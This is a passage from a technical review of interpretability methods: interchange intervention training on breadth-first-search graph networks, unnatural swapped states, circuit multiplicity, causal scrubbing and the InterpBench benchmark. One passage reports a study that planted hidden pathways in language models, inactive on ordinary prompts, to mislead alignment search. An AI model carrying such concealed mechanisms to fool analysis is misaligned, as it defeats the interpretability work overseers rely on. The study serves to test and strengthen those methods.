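| Step supervision | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Invariance to a disconnected subgraph | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
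| Only the bits carried forward, and messages only along edges | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| IIT, one node at a time | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Strict IIT, one node at a time | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Depends on the wiring |
| IIT, any set of nodes | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The row for the restricted state depends on its second condition, that messages travel only along edges, which makes node 3 wait for node 2's bit. If every node can exchange messages with every other, as in most of the CLRS baselines, a network with enough capacity could recompute the distances from the input and pass all the tests on ordinary runs without using its bits.

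An exhaustive check of transitions, like Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's, would reveal the restart fault if it included a case where the start node and all its neighbours are unreached.

Whether strict IIT penalises the fault depends on how the start marker enters the second round. If the marker passes through an unaligned unit, a swap on that unit moves the marker and changes the answer, so the strictness loss penalises the fault. If the output stage receives the marker directly from the input, there is no internal unit to swap, so the loss does not penalise the fault.

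The table also shows a reason to combine methods. IIT on the four-node path rules out the position network only because that network ignores its bits. Only training or tests on larger graphs would expose a network that used its bits correctly on four nodes but mixed in position numbers on larger graphs.

### Designing swaps for graph reasoners

A few searches, limited to arXiv, turned up no published work that applies IIT to CLRS-style reasoners, though such work may exist. The closest work found was *MINAR*, which analyses networks after training rather than training them on interventions. In a Bellman–Ford network with 18,240 connections, most of *MINAR*'s scoring methods recovered the ten-parameter circuit that theory predicts.

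The first design choice is which graphs to swap between. A node's hidden state has the same length on a graph of any size, so one could copy it from a graph of 16 nodes into one of five. The label is harder to handle. A reached bit has the same meaning on every graph, but the CLRS targets for breadth-first search are predecessors, as Rodionov and Prokhorenkova describe. A predecessor is a pointer to a particular node, and a pointer to node 12 has no meaning on a graph of five nodes.

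He and colleagues faced a related problem when they compared a network's activations on an original and an altered input. They kept the same nodes and edges in both and changed only the features, for example by setting every edge weight to zero, so that each activation had a counterpart. For IIT, the equivalent would be to swap only between runs on the same graph with different start nodes. That keeps the labels simple, but a node could store its number of neighbours in the aligned part without being detected, because the base and source always have the same edges and a same-node swap would never change that number. Swaps between different graphs of the same size would reveal this, and they still work for pointers if the altered algorithm defines the next step for a pointer along a missing edge.

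Reached bits have the same type at every node, so the typed swaps that Huang and colleagues used for letters would also work here. For example, a run could take node 4's bit from node 1 of another run. Allowing these swaps on the path graph increases the number of single-node swaps from 64 to 256. The distance network then scores 75.0% and the "or" network 90.6%, slightly lower than before, because a larger share of the swaps change the answer.

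Typed swaps also train the network to represent "reached" in the same way at every node. But if the aligned part is a node's whole hidden state, it may also identify the node, and the swap would then move the node's identity along with its bit. Huang and colleagues left half of each 512-number hidden state free for information other than letters. A graph reasoner could similarly reserve a small block for the bit and keep the node's identity elsewhere. However, this would enlarge the unaligned part, which could hold a shortcut.

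The choice of step matters even more. On a connected graph, the search eventually reaches every node from any non-empty set of reached nodes, so a swap has little effect on a late answer. If the path graph's search spreads three times instead of twice, only two of the 64 swaps still change the answer, and the distance network scores 96.9%. If it spreads four times, no swap changes the answer, and the network scores 100%.

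IIT on the final reached set could therefore give almost no training signal. One remedy is to compare the network with the altered algorithm after every later step, not just the last. Comparing predecessors also helps, because they record how the search reached each node. Suppose the start node points to itself, and we copy node 4's bit and pointer from a run that starts at node 4 into one that starts at node 1. Node 4 still points to itself when the search ends, whereas in the ordinary run from node 1 it points to node 3.

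Training also has to take the number of rounds from the altered run, whereas the CLRS baselines take it from the recorded hints. Switching on node 4's bit in the run from node 1 lets the search finish after two spreads instead of three, so the recorded hints would give the wrong count.

Finally, if a swap changes only the predicted hints, the hidden state carried forward may still contain the old bit. The aligned part should include both the hints and the hidden state, or strict IIT should penalise whatever the hidden state adds.

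The restart network can also use recall to turn the start node back on. Recall cannot be removed entirely, because breadth-first search needs the edges at every step, but the search needs the start marker only once. Feeding in the marker at the beginning and only the edges afterwards would prevent this use of recall, though the network could still store the marker in an unaligned part of its hidden state.

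The strictness loss needs a similar exception for the encoded edges. If it treats them as an unaligned component and swaps them between different graphs, it will penalise the network for using the graph it is supposed to search. The edges are already an input to the target causal model, so the alignment should include them.

### States that no ordinary run produces

The swap that first exposed the distance network produced the bits (1, 1, 0, 1). Ordinary search never produces this pattern, because the set of reached nodes grows outward from one start node and cannot have a gap. It is therefore unclear whether a network should be judged by what it does in such a state.

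Swaps easily create states that don't occur naturally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that swapping individual coordinates will eventually produce such a state unless the set of natural states is a box aligned with the coordinates. In the path graph, a box containing every natural state would have to include all 16 four-bit patterns, but only four occur after the first spread.

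One argument for using these states is that an algorithm, defined as a causal model, has rules that give a next state for every setting of the variables, including (1, 1, 0, 1). *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) bases its definition of constructive abstraction on strong abstraction, which covers every intervention on the algorithm. By that standard, a network that handles only familiar states does not implement breadth-first search. Geiger and colleagues also train on unfamiliar states, including the one in their "and" example.

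The counterargument is that a network's behaviour in an unnatural state may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant and colleagues describe hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output during an intervention. In one of their examples, an intervention appears to confirm a hypothesis about the network's mechanism because it produces the predicted answer, but it does so only by activating a unit that no natural input activates.

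In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how easily this can happen by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then used distributed alignment search, which keeps the model's weights fixed and learns which part of the hidden state to swap. On a task about gendered pronouns, when the planted pathways were visible in individual units, 81% to 100% of the search's successful swaps worked mainly through those pathways.

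The evidence from unmodified models is more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a verb-agreement task, but only when Liu and Chen deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. Their check can miss pathways where each unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

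IIT might create this problem because it changes the weights. Suppose a network uses distances whenever its bits agree with them and applies the breadth-first rule only when they disagree. It would pass every swap but never use the rule on ordinary inputs. Liu and Chen did not study networks trained with IIT, so it is unclear how often training produces such a network.

Grant and colleagues argue that whether an unnatural state is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to support. They propose a loss that keeps swapped states closer to natural ones. For each swap, the loss averages natural hidden states that have the variable values the swap should produce, and penalises the distance from that average. This loss would suit the "and" network. After the failed swap, both variables should be true, as they are on an ordinary input, but the network's activations are 0.45 and 0.50 instead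 of 0.50 and 0.55. For (1, 1, 0, 1), there are no natural states to average because the algorithm never has that combination of values.

Testing only whole-state swaps would avoid such patterns, because these swaps always copy a complete set of bits from an ordinary run. They expose the distance, "or" and restart networks but miss others. Suppose every node's aligned part stores the number of the start node, and the network computes distances from that node in the last round. A whole-state swap copies the stored number, so the network passes all 16 swaps without spreading reached status from neighbour to neighbour. Swapping node 3 alone, from a run starting at 4 into a run starting at 1, exposes this network. Node 4 should then become reached, but its copy of the start number is still 1.

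This swap leaves the bits (1, 1, 1, 0), a pattern that also occurs in runs without swaps. Only ten of the 64 single-node swaps create a pattern that never occurs in those runs, and only four of those ten change the algorithm's answer. If we exclude all ten, the distance network still fails ten of the remaining 54. The "or" network's four failures are all among those 54 too.

A stricter rule that required the bits to be natural for the particular start node and step would leave only the 36 swaps that change nothing, because the start node determines the bits after the first spread. The distance network passes all 36, so any test that can expose it must make the state disagree with the input. Researchers can still report familiar and unfamiliar patterns separately. Failures on familiar patterns are strong evidence against the claim that the network runs breadth-first search. Failures only on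 unfamiliar patterns rule out the stronger claim that the network follows the algorithm from every state, but it might still do so on ordinary runs.

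## What a perfect intervention score does and does not prove

Networks trained with IIT or strict IIT can reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy. One objection to treating the algorithm inside such a network as known is that the score measures what training optimised.

### Testing a network on its training objective

A network whose swaps all have the right effects satisfies the definition of causal abstraction, even if it was trained to do so. Because the IIT loss falls as swaps succeed, a high score could mean only that the training worked. This circularity matters when someone uses the score to draw a further conclusion, for example that the network will respond correctly to new inputs, or that it relies on the aligned parts in ordinary runs.

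Step supervision has the same problem if researchers judge a network by its hint accuracy. For an independent test, they can use swaps on a network trained on hints, or decode the hints from a network trained on swaps.

The usual reply to the circularity objection is to test on held-out pairs of inputs, but some of these pairs are more demanding than others. A thousand inputs make a million ordered pairs. If training uses a tenth of them, each input appears about a hundred times as the base and a hundred times as the source, so a held-out pair only recombines familiar inputs. Pairs of entirely new inputs are a harder test, and new kinds of input are harder still. On MNIST-PVR, IIT without typed swaps reached near-perfect swap accuracy, but this did not carry over to digits in unfamiliar positions.

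Success on held-out swaps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for alignments that distributed alignment search learns on models that are already trained. The paper tests a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that a language model gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. Suppose a hidden state contains a number $n$, which makes the verb plural when it is positive, and a number $g$, which records gender and has no effect on the output. "The man" has $n = -0.5$ and $g = -1$, and "the woman" has $n = -0.5$ and $g = 1$, so both get a singular verb.

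If the alignment instead swaps the sum $n + g$ and leaves the difference $n - g$ alone, the base input "the man" keeps its difference of 0.5, while its sum changes from −1.5 to 0.5, the value for "the woman". Solving for $n$ gives 0.5, so the verb becomes plural, as the absurd hypothesis predicts. The swap has connected $n$ and $g$, which the model itself never does. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

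Sutter and colleagues found a more plausible case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. They tested whether it computes a carry bit. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. An alignment only slightly more flexible than a rotation of the hidden state produced the predicted answers on held-out pairs. But when they removed the two directions that this alignment used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.12% when they removed two random directions. The model hardly needed the supposed carry bit to add, although other components may have compensated for its removal.

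Removal revealed a problem that swaps had missed, so tests of IIT networks should likewise include interventions that training did not use. Gupta and colleagues did this with mean and zero ablation, although the two can give different results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in ordinary language models, zero ablation and resampling (replacing activations with those from other inputs) gave completely contradictory results for the same neurons. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand which interventions would count against their claim.

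Swaps also cannot reveal the shortcut in the earlier network that uses distances whenever its bits agree with them, because its output always matches what the breadth-first rule gives for the current bits. At the level of the target causal model, the network does implement breadth-first search, since that model does not specify how a network carries out each rule. Excluding the shortcut requires a more detailed hypothesis.

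### Several explanations for one network

A second objection is that other algorithms might explain the same network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

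They searched in two ways. The first started from the network, listing every possible circuit, running each one with the rest of the network removed, and keeping those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each remaining circuit's neurons as logic gates. For example, a neuron that adds two bits has the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an "or" gate if 1 and 2 both count as true, and an "and" gate if only 2 does. A reading was valid if it fitted the neurons before and after it. The search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

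The second search starts from an algorithm, as IIT does. Méloux and colleagues took two of the 56 formulas for XOR that such a network could follow and looked for groups of neurons that could act as each intermediate variable. They found 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula. This count excludes alignments covered by a more inclusive one.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

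Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

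If a network stores a bit in one layer and copies it to the next, an alignment with either layer can pass every swap. This ambiguity is harmless because both alignments support the same algorithm. When two separate parts hold the bit in parallel, a successful swap on one is evidence against an alignment with the other. Suppose a swap sets the first part to 1 while the second stays at 0. If the output follows the first, it cannot also follow the second in that state.

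Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained without IIT, so their counts do not show how many explanations remain after it. The counts dropped with additional tasks, which suggests that extra training constraints can reduce the number of explanations, and IIT adds many constraints. They also propose stricter criteria that would require a causal reason for leaving any component out of an explanation. The strictness loss trains networks to meet a similar requirement.

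A network can still implement a given algorithm when a second description of the network is also valid. The second description only rules out the claim that the network runs this algorithm and no other.

### Fitting any algorithm with a flexible alignment

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* presents a more radical objection. It concerns alignments that first transform a layer's activations with a reversible function, then swap some of the transformed numbers, and finally transform the result back. If that function can be as complicated as one likes, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

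- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the alignment recover the input from each hidden state, and the third guarantees that some hidden state produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts after a swap. The alignment can then map each swapped state to one that produces that answer, so it works like an enormous lookup table and the network contributes little.

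Experiments showed that training can find such alignments. One used a small network that decided almost perfectly whether two pairs of vectors had the same relation, equal or unequal. When the alignment was a rotation, accuracy on swaps fell sharply in the third layer. With a flexible non-linear alignment, it was close to perfect in every layer, and even networks with random weights scored over 80%. The exception was an algorithm that merely copies the first vector, which stayed near 50% with every alignment, probably because the non-linear function was still too small.

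The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. Non-linear alignments reached 100% accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this case. In the model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer alignment was nearly perfect at every stage, while the accuracy of rotations rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did. However, the non-linear alignments had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were absent from training.

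Limiting the search to linear alignments helps but does not rule out parasite features. Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can produce them whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

IIT avoids most of this problem because the researcher chooses the alignment before training, usually as a plain list of neurons, so the alignment has no adjustable part that could encode a lookup table. Training can still build a lookup table in the weights, but that table is then part of the network itself, and testing on new inputs can show how far the network generalises. A network with random weights can't get a high score through a flexible alignment here, so the score is evidence about the trained network.

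Trying several layers and keeping the best, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT, reintroduces much less freedom in choosing the alignment than learning it does. Each attempt trains a separate network, and a success is a property of that network. Picking the highest score can overstate it through luck, but retesting the chosen network on a fresh test set corrects this.

A perfect score does not rule out rival algorithms. The theorem applies to IIT networks too, so if one meets the five assumptions, every other suitable algorithm for its task also fits it under some alignment. The intended algorithm's alignment is far simpler, which is a natural reason to prefer it, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers could test rival algorithms with the same kind of alignment, such as groups of whole neurons,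 and report those scores as well. If a rival also reached 100%, swaps under that kind of alignment could not single out the intended algorithm.

### What a finite sample of swaps can establish

Suppose a million randomly chosen swaps, none of them used in training, all succeed. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is below about three in a million. In the language experiment described earlier, with 250 billion possible pairs, that would still allow about 750,000 failures. More swaps would lower the limit, but no sample can prove that the failure rate is zero.

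Researchers are more likely to make a false claim when they test many candidate circuits and keep the best. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for small sets of attention heads in GPT-2-sized models. It set the required accuracy half a percentage point above the best set's true accuracy, so any claim of success was false. Testing every candidate on 100 prompts still produced a false claim 38% of the time, and testing on 2,000 prompts produced one 16% of the time.

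The proposed remedy is a test that keeps drawing new swaps until the evidence is strong enough, with the chance of a false claim held below 5%. The number of swaps needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true and required accuracy, so halving the gap quadruples the number. In language models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, the test confirmed 220 of 223 claims with between 32 and about 45,000 swaps each. Testing claims that no smaller circuit would work took more swaps, with 100,000 to 300,000 needed to rule out every pair of heads in a model.

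IIT fixes the circuit beforehand, so there is no search over candidates, but training can introduce a similar bias. Gupta and colleagues trained each model until it scored 100% on a validation set. Stopping at that point makes it more likely that the score is high partly by chance, so a fair estimate needs inputs that weren't used to decide when to stop.

### Circuits with formal guarantees

Formal verification uses a proof instead of a sample. A verifier calculates bounds on a network's outputs over a whole continuous region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use one in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* to check circuits in image classifiers. They join the full network to a copy in which only the circuit is active, feed the same image to both, and have the verifier check whether any image in the region could make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

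All the circuits verified in this way stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. For comparison, the table shows how many of the circuits found by testing sampled images did so.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Average size, sampled | Average size, verified | Average time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
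| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sizes count neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others. Finding a circuit from samples took less than a second.

A second guarantee is closer to strict IIT. It applies when the components outside the circuit take their activations from any other image in a region, which amounts to swapping all the unaligned components at once from infinitely many source inputs. For circuits found with zero or mean ablation, the guarantee held in only 33% to 63% of cases. It always held for verified circuits, which took up to 90 minutes each. Running the same check on a network trained with strict IIT would replace sampled swaps with a proof, at least for the chosen base inputs.

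These guarantees hold only near the images the researchers chose. They also concern how closely a circuit matches the full network, not an algorithm, so they do not establish what any component represents. The networks are small standard models from a verification competition, and Hadad and colleagues say current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. For an algorithm with few states, an exhaustive check like the one Rodionov and Prokhorenkova made by hand can prove more.

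### Where causal scrubbing gives a different verdict

Interchange intervention accuracy is not the only way to score a hypothesis about a network. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses causal scrubbing, which makes only those swaps that should leave the answer unchanged if the hypothesis is right. It works backwards from the output:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input and note the value of each variable.
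2. Replace each aligned part of the network with its activation on another input that gives the variable the same value.
3. Replace everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from a random input.
4. Compare the network's average score with its average score before the replacements.

Causal scrubbing first copies parts of the network so that every path from input to output has its own copy and can receive its own input.

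The table shows how the verdicts differ on the path graph 1–2–3–4. It includes the earlier networks and an "isolated" network, which follows the breadth-first rule except that its second spread ignores any reached node with no reached neighbour. In an ordinary run, no such node exists after the first spread. The figures cover every case, with the irrelevant parts taken from one random run.

| Network | Swapping one node's bit | Causal scrubbing |
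|---|---|---|
| Distance | 78.1% | 37.5% |
| "Or" | 93.8% | 62.5% |
| Restart | 100% | 87.5% |
| Isolated | 81.3% | 100% |

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of the first three networks because it replaces the distances or the start marker that they wrongly use. Its scores equal those for swapping all four bits together, since keeping the bits and replacing the rest gives the same states as keeping the rest and replacing the bits. It catches the restart network even if the start marker comes directly from the input, because that path has its own copy of the input. Strict IIT misses this case. But causal scrubbing never changes the value of a bit, so it cannot show how the isolated network handles a pattern such as (1, 1, 0, 1).

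Erik and his co-authors describe further disagreements between these methods in a comparison on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Causal scrubbing accepts the hypothesis that every part of the network is relevant and stores everything it receives. This hypothesis explains nothing, but it allows no replacements, so the score cannot fall. Averaging can also hide errors. If replacements make the output too high by 1 half the time and too low by 1 the other half, the average is unchanged, but interchange intervention accuracy counts each of these as a failure.

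Both methods check only the output, so both can accept variables that the network does not have. In the extreme case where a task's answer is always the same, any hypothesis about the intermediate steps passes. Full causal abstraction also compares the intermediate variables after each intervention, so 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a model with several intermediate variables does not establish it, as Erik and his co-authors point out. Geiger and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem by keeping only one intermediate variable at a time.

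### Claims and the evidence they need

The claims below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and each also requires the evidence for those above it. The last column gives an example that satisfies that row's claim but not the next.

| Claim | Evidence | Training aimed at it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoder can read the variable from the network | Accurate decoding on new inputs | Step supervision | The adding network stores the sum in a neuron with no effect |
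| The output depends on the part that holds the variable | Changing that part changes the output | Restricting the state | The "or" network uses its bits but also a distance shortcut |
| Each variable has the effect the algorithm predicts | New single swaps under an alignment fixed beforehand, with separate scores for swaps that change the answer | IIT | The restart network passes every single swap |
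| The variables also work correctly together | Joint swaps, with a different source input for each variable | IIT with joint swaps | In the network for $3x+2$, two unaligned units cancel |
| Unaligned components do not affect the answer | Swaps of random subsets of them, or causal scrubbing | Strict IIT with random subsets | A network can use its bits correctly on four nodes but rely on position numbers on larger graphs |
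| All this holds for new kinds of input | The same swaps on larger or differently built inputs | Invariance losses, in part | An unaligned unit can add a constant that only zero ablation removes |
| The algorithm describes the network under every intervention tested | Interventions that training did not use, with a stated limit on the failure rate or a proof | None of the methods described here | Another algorithm may fit under another alignment |

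## Networks with trained-in algorithms as tests for interpretability methods

Researchers can check a circuit-finding method only on a network whose real circuit they already know, and they rarely know the real circuit of an ordinarily trained network.

Circuits that people have worked out by hand are a doubtful substitute, because when a method disagrees with one, the circuit may be wrong. The best-known one is in GPT-2 small and completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues swapped activations into that model's components, one at a time, on 10,000 such sentences. Swaps inside the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% outside it, and some components outside had larger effects than some inside. These averages exclude the first layer's MLP, which the original analysis did not study. Swapping activations into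 it changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

The alternative is to make networks around an algorithm chosen beforehand.

| Network | How researchers make it | Why they think they know its algorithm | How it differs from an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformer | A tool turns a program into weights | The weights come from the program | Most weights and activations are zero |
| Trained graph network | Gradient descent on the right answers | Theory predicts the solution, or analysis suggests it | Its layers resemble the algorithm's steps |
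| SIIT transformer | Strict IIT on a compiled program | Swaps have the effects the program predicts | Training separates the circuit from everything else |

### Compiled transformers

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a program written in RASP into a transformer. RASP is a language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. For example, a program can compute the fraction of "x" tokens so far by marking each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averaging the marks up to the current position. An MLP can do the marking and an attention head can do the averaging. Tracr sets the weights directly instead of training them, so there is little doubt about which circuit the transformer uses.

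A compiled transformer looks very little like a trained network, though. Gupta and colleagues point out that it uses only a small portion of its activations for the task. It also has no superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A method could score well on such a network mainly by discarding the parts that are zero. Lindner and colleagues also compressed the vectors through which the components communicate, but this leaves the structure unchanged, and some components are still entirely zero.

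### What a trained graph network computes

He and colleagues built their toolbox, MINAR, for networks that learn by gradient descent. Their Bellman–Ford network has two layers, one for each step of the algorithm. Each layer takes a minimum over a node's neighbours, as the algorithm does when it updates the distance $d_v$ of node $v$ from the start node:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u}\,\{d_u + w_{uv}\}$$

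where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge from $u$ to $v$. The training loss was the squared error of the output distances plus an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and pushes unneeded ones towards zero. The network received no hints. Its training graphs had at most six nodes, and the test graphs had up to 200.

To find the circuit, the toolbox runs the network on a graph and on a copy with altered features. It then scores the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ by edge attribution patching:

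$$\mathrm{score}(i,j) = (z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the activations of neuron $i$ on the original and the altered graph, and the derivative measures how strongly the loss depends on neuron $j$. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the connection carried the altered value, without running the network again for each connection. Because the same neurons operate at every node, the toolbox averages the scores over nodes and graphs. It then goes through the connections from highest score to lowest. For each one, it adds the highest-scoring path from input to output that contains it, so no connection in the circuit is cut off from the input or the output.

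The search recovered a circuit of ten connections. On its own, this circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578, and removing it raised the loss above 21,000. The correct answer was known because Nerem and colleagues had shown in 2025 that a suitable network with a sparsity penalty must learn Bellman–Ford. Four networks trained from other random starting weights had circuits with the same function in different neurons.

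This was an easy test, because the L1 penalty had already removed almost all the other connections. Ranking connections by the size of their weights also recovered the ten. The task would have been harder earlier in training. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the network already did well on large graphs, but its circuit had 73 connections. The circuit shrank to 31 connections after 2,000 passes and ten by 3,000. The theory provides an answer only for the end of training.

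The trained network with the distance shortcut for breadth-first search shows what can happen without such a theory. It classified every node in the test graphs correctly as reachable or not, so a researcher might have recorded breadth-first search as its known algorithm. But its output for reachability was

$$2.6463 - 0.2927\,h$$

where $h$ is a neuron that represents the shortest-path distance. The network calls a node reachable when $h$ is below about 9. A method that correctly found this shortcut would have lost marks against an answer key that assumed breadth-first search.

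He and colleagues also studied a network with 99,712 connections that had learned seven CLRS tasks together, some of them poorly (36.42% on depth-first search). Its true circuits are unknown, so they checked whether the network's predictions stayed the same when only the proposed circuit remained and changed when they removed it. Ranking by weight size, which had recovered the ten-connection circuit, did worst on most of the seven tasks. A score based on the gradient of each weight, the only method that had missed the ten-connection circuit, often beat attribution patching. The poor results for weight size are partly expected, because that ranking gives the same circuit for every task. Still, the methods that did best on a network with a known circuit did not do best on another graph network.

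### The 86 models of InterpBench

InterpBench consists of 85 SIIT transformers that implement RASP programs and one that implements a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from a collection called TracrBench.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports that 48 of the 86 models duplicate the circuits of eight others at the level of detail the benchmark uses for scoring, so the set is less varied than 86 separate circuits would be. Many of the programs apply a function to each number separately, such as squaring it or adding 1, and these programs can all use the same parts of the transformer.

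In a 2024 blog post, Evan and Garriga-Alonso write that some of the early tasks do not work as intended and others are pure memorisation. They name five as the most robust:

- the fraction of "x" so far;
- the difference between open and closed brackets;
- labelling tokens by frequency;
- removing consecutive duplicates;
- extracting unique tokens.

All five are among the eight tasks on which zero ablation of unaligned components changed some answers. The claim to know the circuit is therefore weaker for the most useful tasks.

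Gupta and colleagues tested in two ways whether SIIT models resemble ordinarily trained ones. First, they used the KL divergence to compare the weight distributions of transformers for the fraction-of-"x" task. Second, they ran the circuit-finding method ACDC at many thresholds and measured accuracy at each one after mean-ablating everything ACDC rejected. They then calculated how closely these accuracies followed those of an ordinary transformer, averaged over five tasks.

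| Compared with an ordinary transformer | Tracr | SIIT | IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of weights (lower is closer) | 6.87 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of accuracies (higher is closer) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

SIIT models are much closer than compiled ones on both measures. IIT models are slightly closer still, though Gupta and colleagues consider that difference too small to interpret. For these comparisons they gave all the networks the compiled transformer's architecture, without the benchmark models' extra attention heads, so they tested close relatives of the benchmark models rather than the models themselves. Similar weights also don't imply a similar organisation. The benchmark transformers derived from Tracr are known to lack the normalisation layers that typical transformers have before every component.

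### Which methods find the known circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models. ACDC works backwards from the output, replaces the value on each connection in turn, and drops the connection if the output hardly changes. Node subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many, and edge subnetwork probing does the same for connections. Edge attribution patching uses the gradient formula given above, and its integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over several points between the original and the altered input.

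A method's score on each model was its AUROC, roughly the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The effect size in the table is the chance that ACDC's score on a random model is higher than the other method's score on a random model, so 0.5 means no difference between the methods.

| Method compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
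|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.910 |

ACDC clearly beat node-level subnetwork probing, although the two had performed about equally in an earlier comparison that relied largely on circuits found by hand. ACDC did not differ significantly from attribution patching with integrated gradients. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two methods are equally good, but 16 models are too few to rule out a modest difference.

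The reported p-values don't match the test that Gupta and colleagues name, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. With 16 scores per method, an effect size of 0.742 would give a p-value of about 0.02 in that test, but the reported value is 0.0004. Their figures fit a paired test, which compares the methods model by model and suits this design better. The choice of test matters most when comparing ACDC with edge-level subnetwork probing, where the unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.7. ACDC's lead over that method seems fairly consistent, but it is tiny compared with the differences between tasks.

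Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT models, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap succeeded. Small gradients could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Suppose a network gives the right answer with a score of 10, and replacing one connection's value would lower the score to −10, flipping the answer. The logistic loss would rise by about 10. But the gradient at the starting point is only 0.000045, so attribution patching predicts a rise of 20 × 0.000045, or 0.0009. The integrated version uses the average gradient along the path between the two inputs. If the score falls evenly along that path, the average is 0.5, and the predicted rise is 20 × 0.5, or 10, which is correct.

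If all gradients were smaller by the same factor, the ranking of connections would not change. The ranking becomes less accurate when some parts of the network have much smaller gradients than others, and nobody has measured how often this happens in these models. The integrated version's good results fit this explanation, but subnetwork probing also depends on gradients, and its edge version performed nearly as well as ACDC.

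Flaws in the ground-truth circuits could also affect the scores. For example, in the model that copies its input, a method scores lower if it reasonably leaves out a circuit component that has no measurable effect.

### More models, and a network trained to find circuits

The methods above analyse each model from scratch. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* instead trains a graph neural network on transformers with known circuits and then applies it to new transformers. Each transformer is represented as a graph, with its components as nodes and the connections between them as edges, and the graph neural network predicts which edges belong to the circuit.

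This requires many different examples, but only eight of the paper's 30 attempted additions from TracrBench gave usable models. Besides the 21 failures mentioned earlier, one program did not compile within the time limit. One of the existing InterpBench models was also defective. The failures could come from the training method, harder programs or too little tuning. Whatever the cause, a benchmark made this way includes only algorithms that strict IIT can train in, and interpretability methods might do better or worse on the rest.

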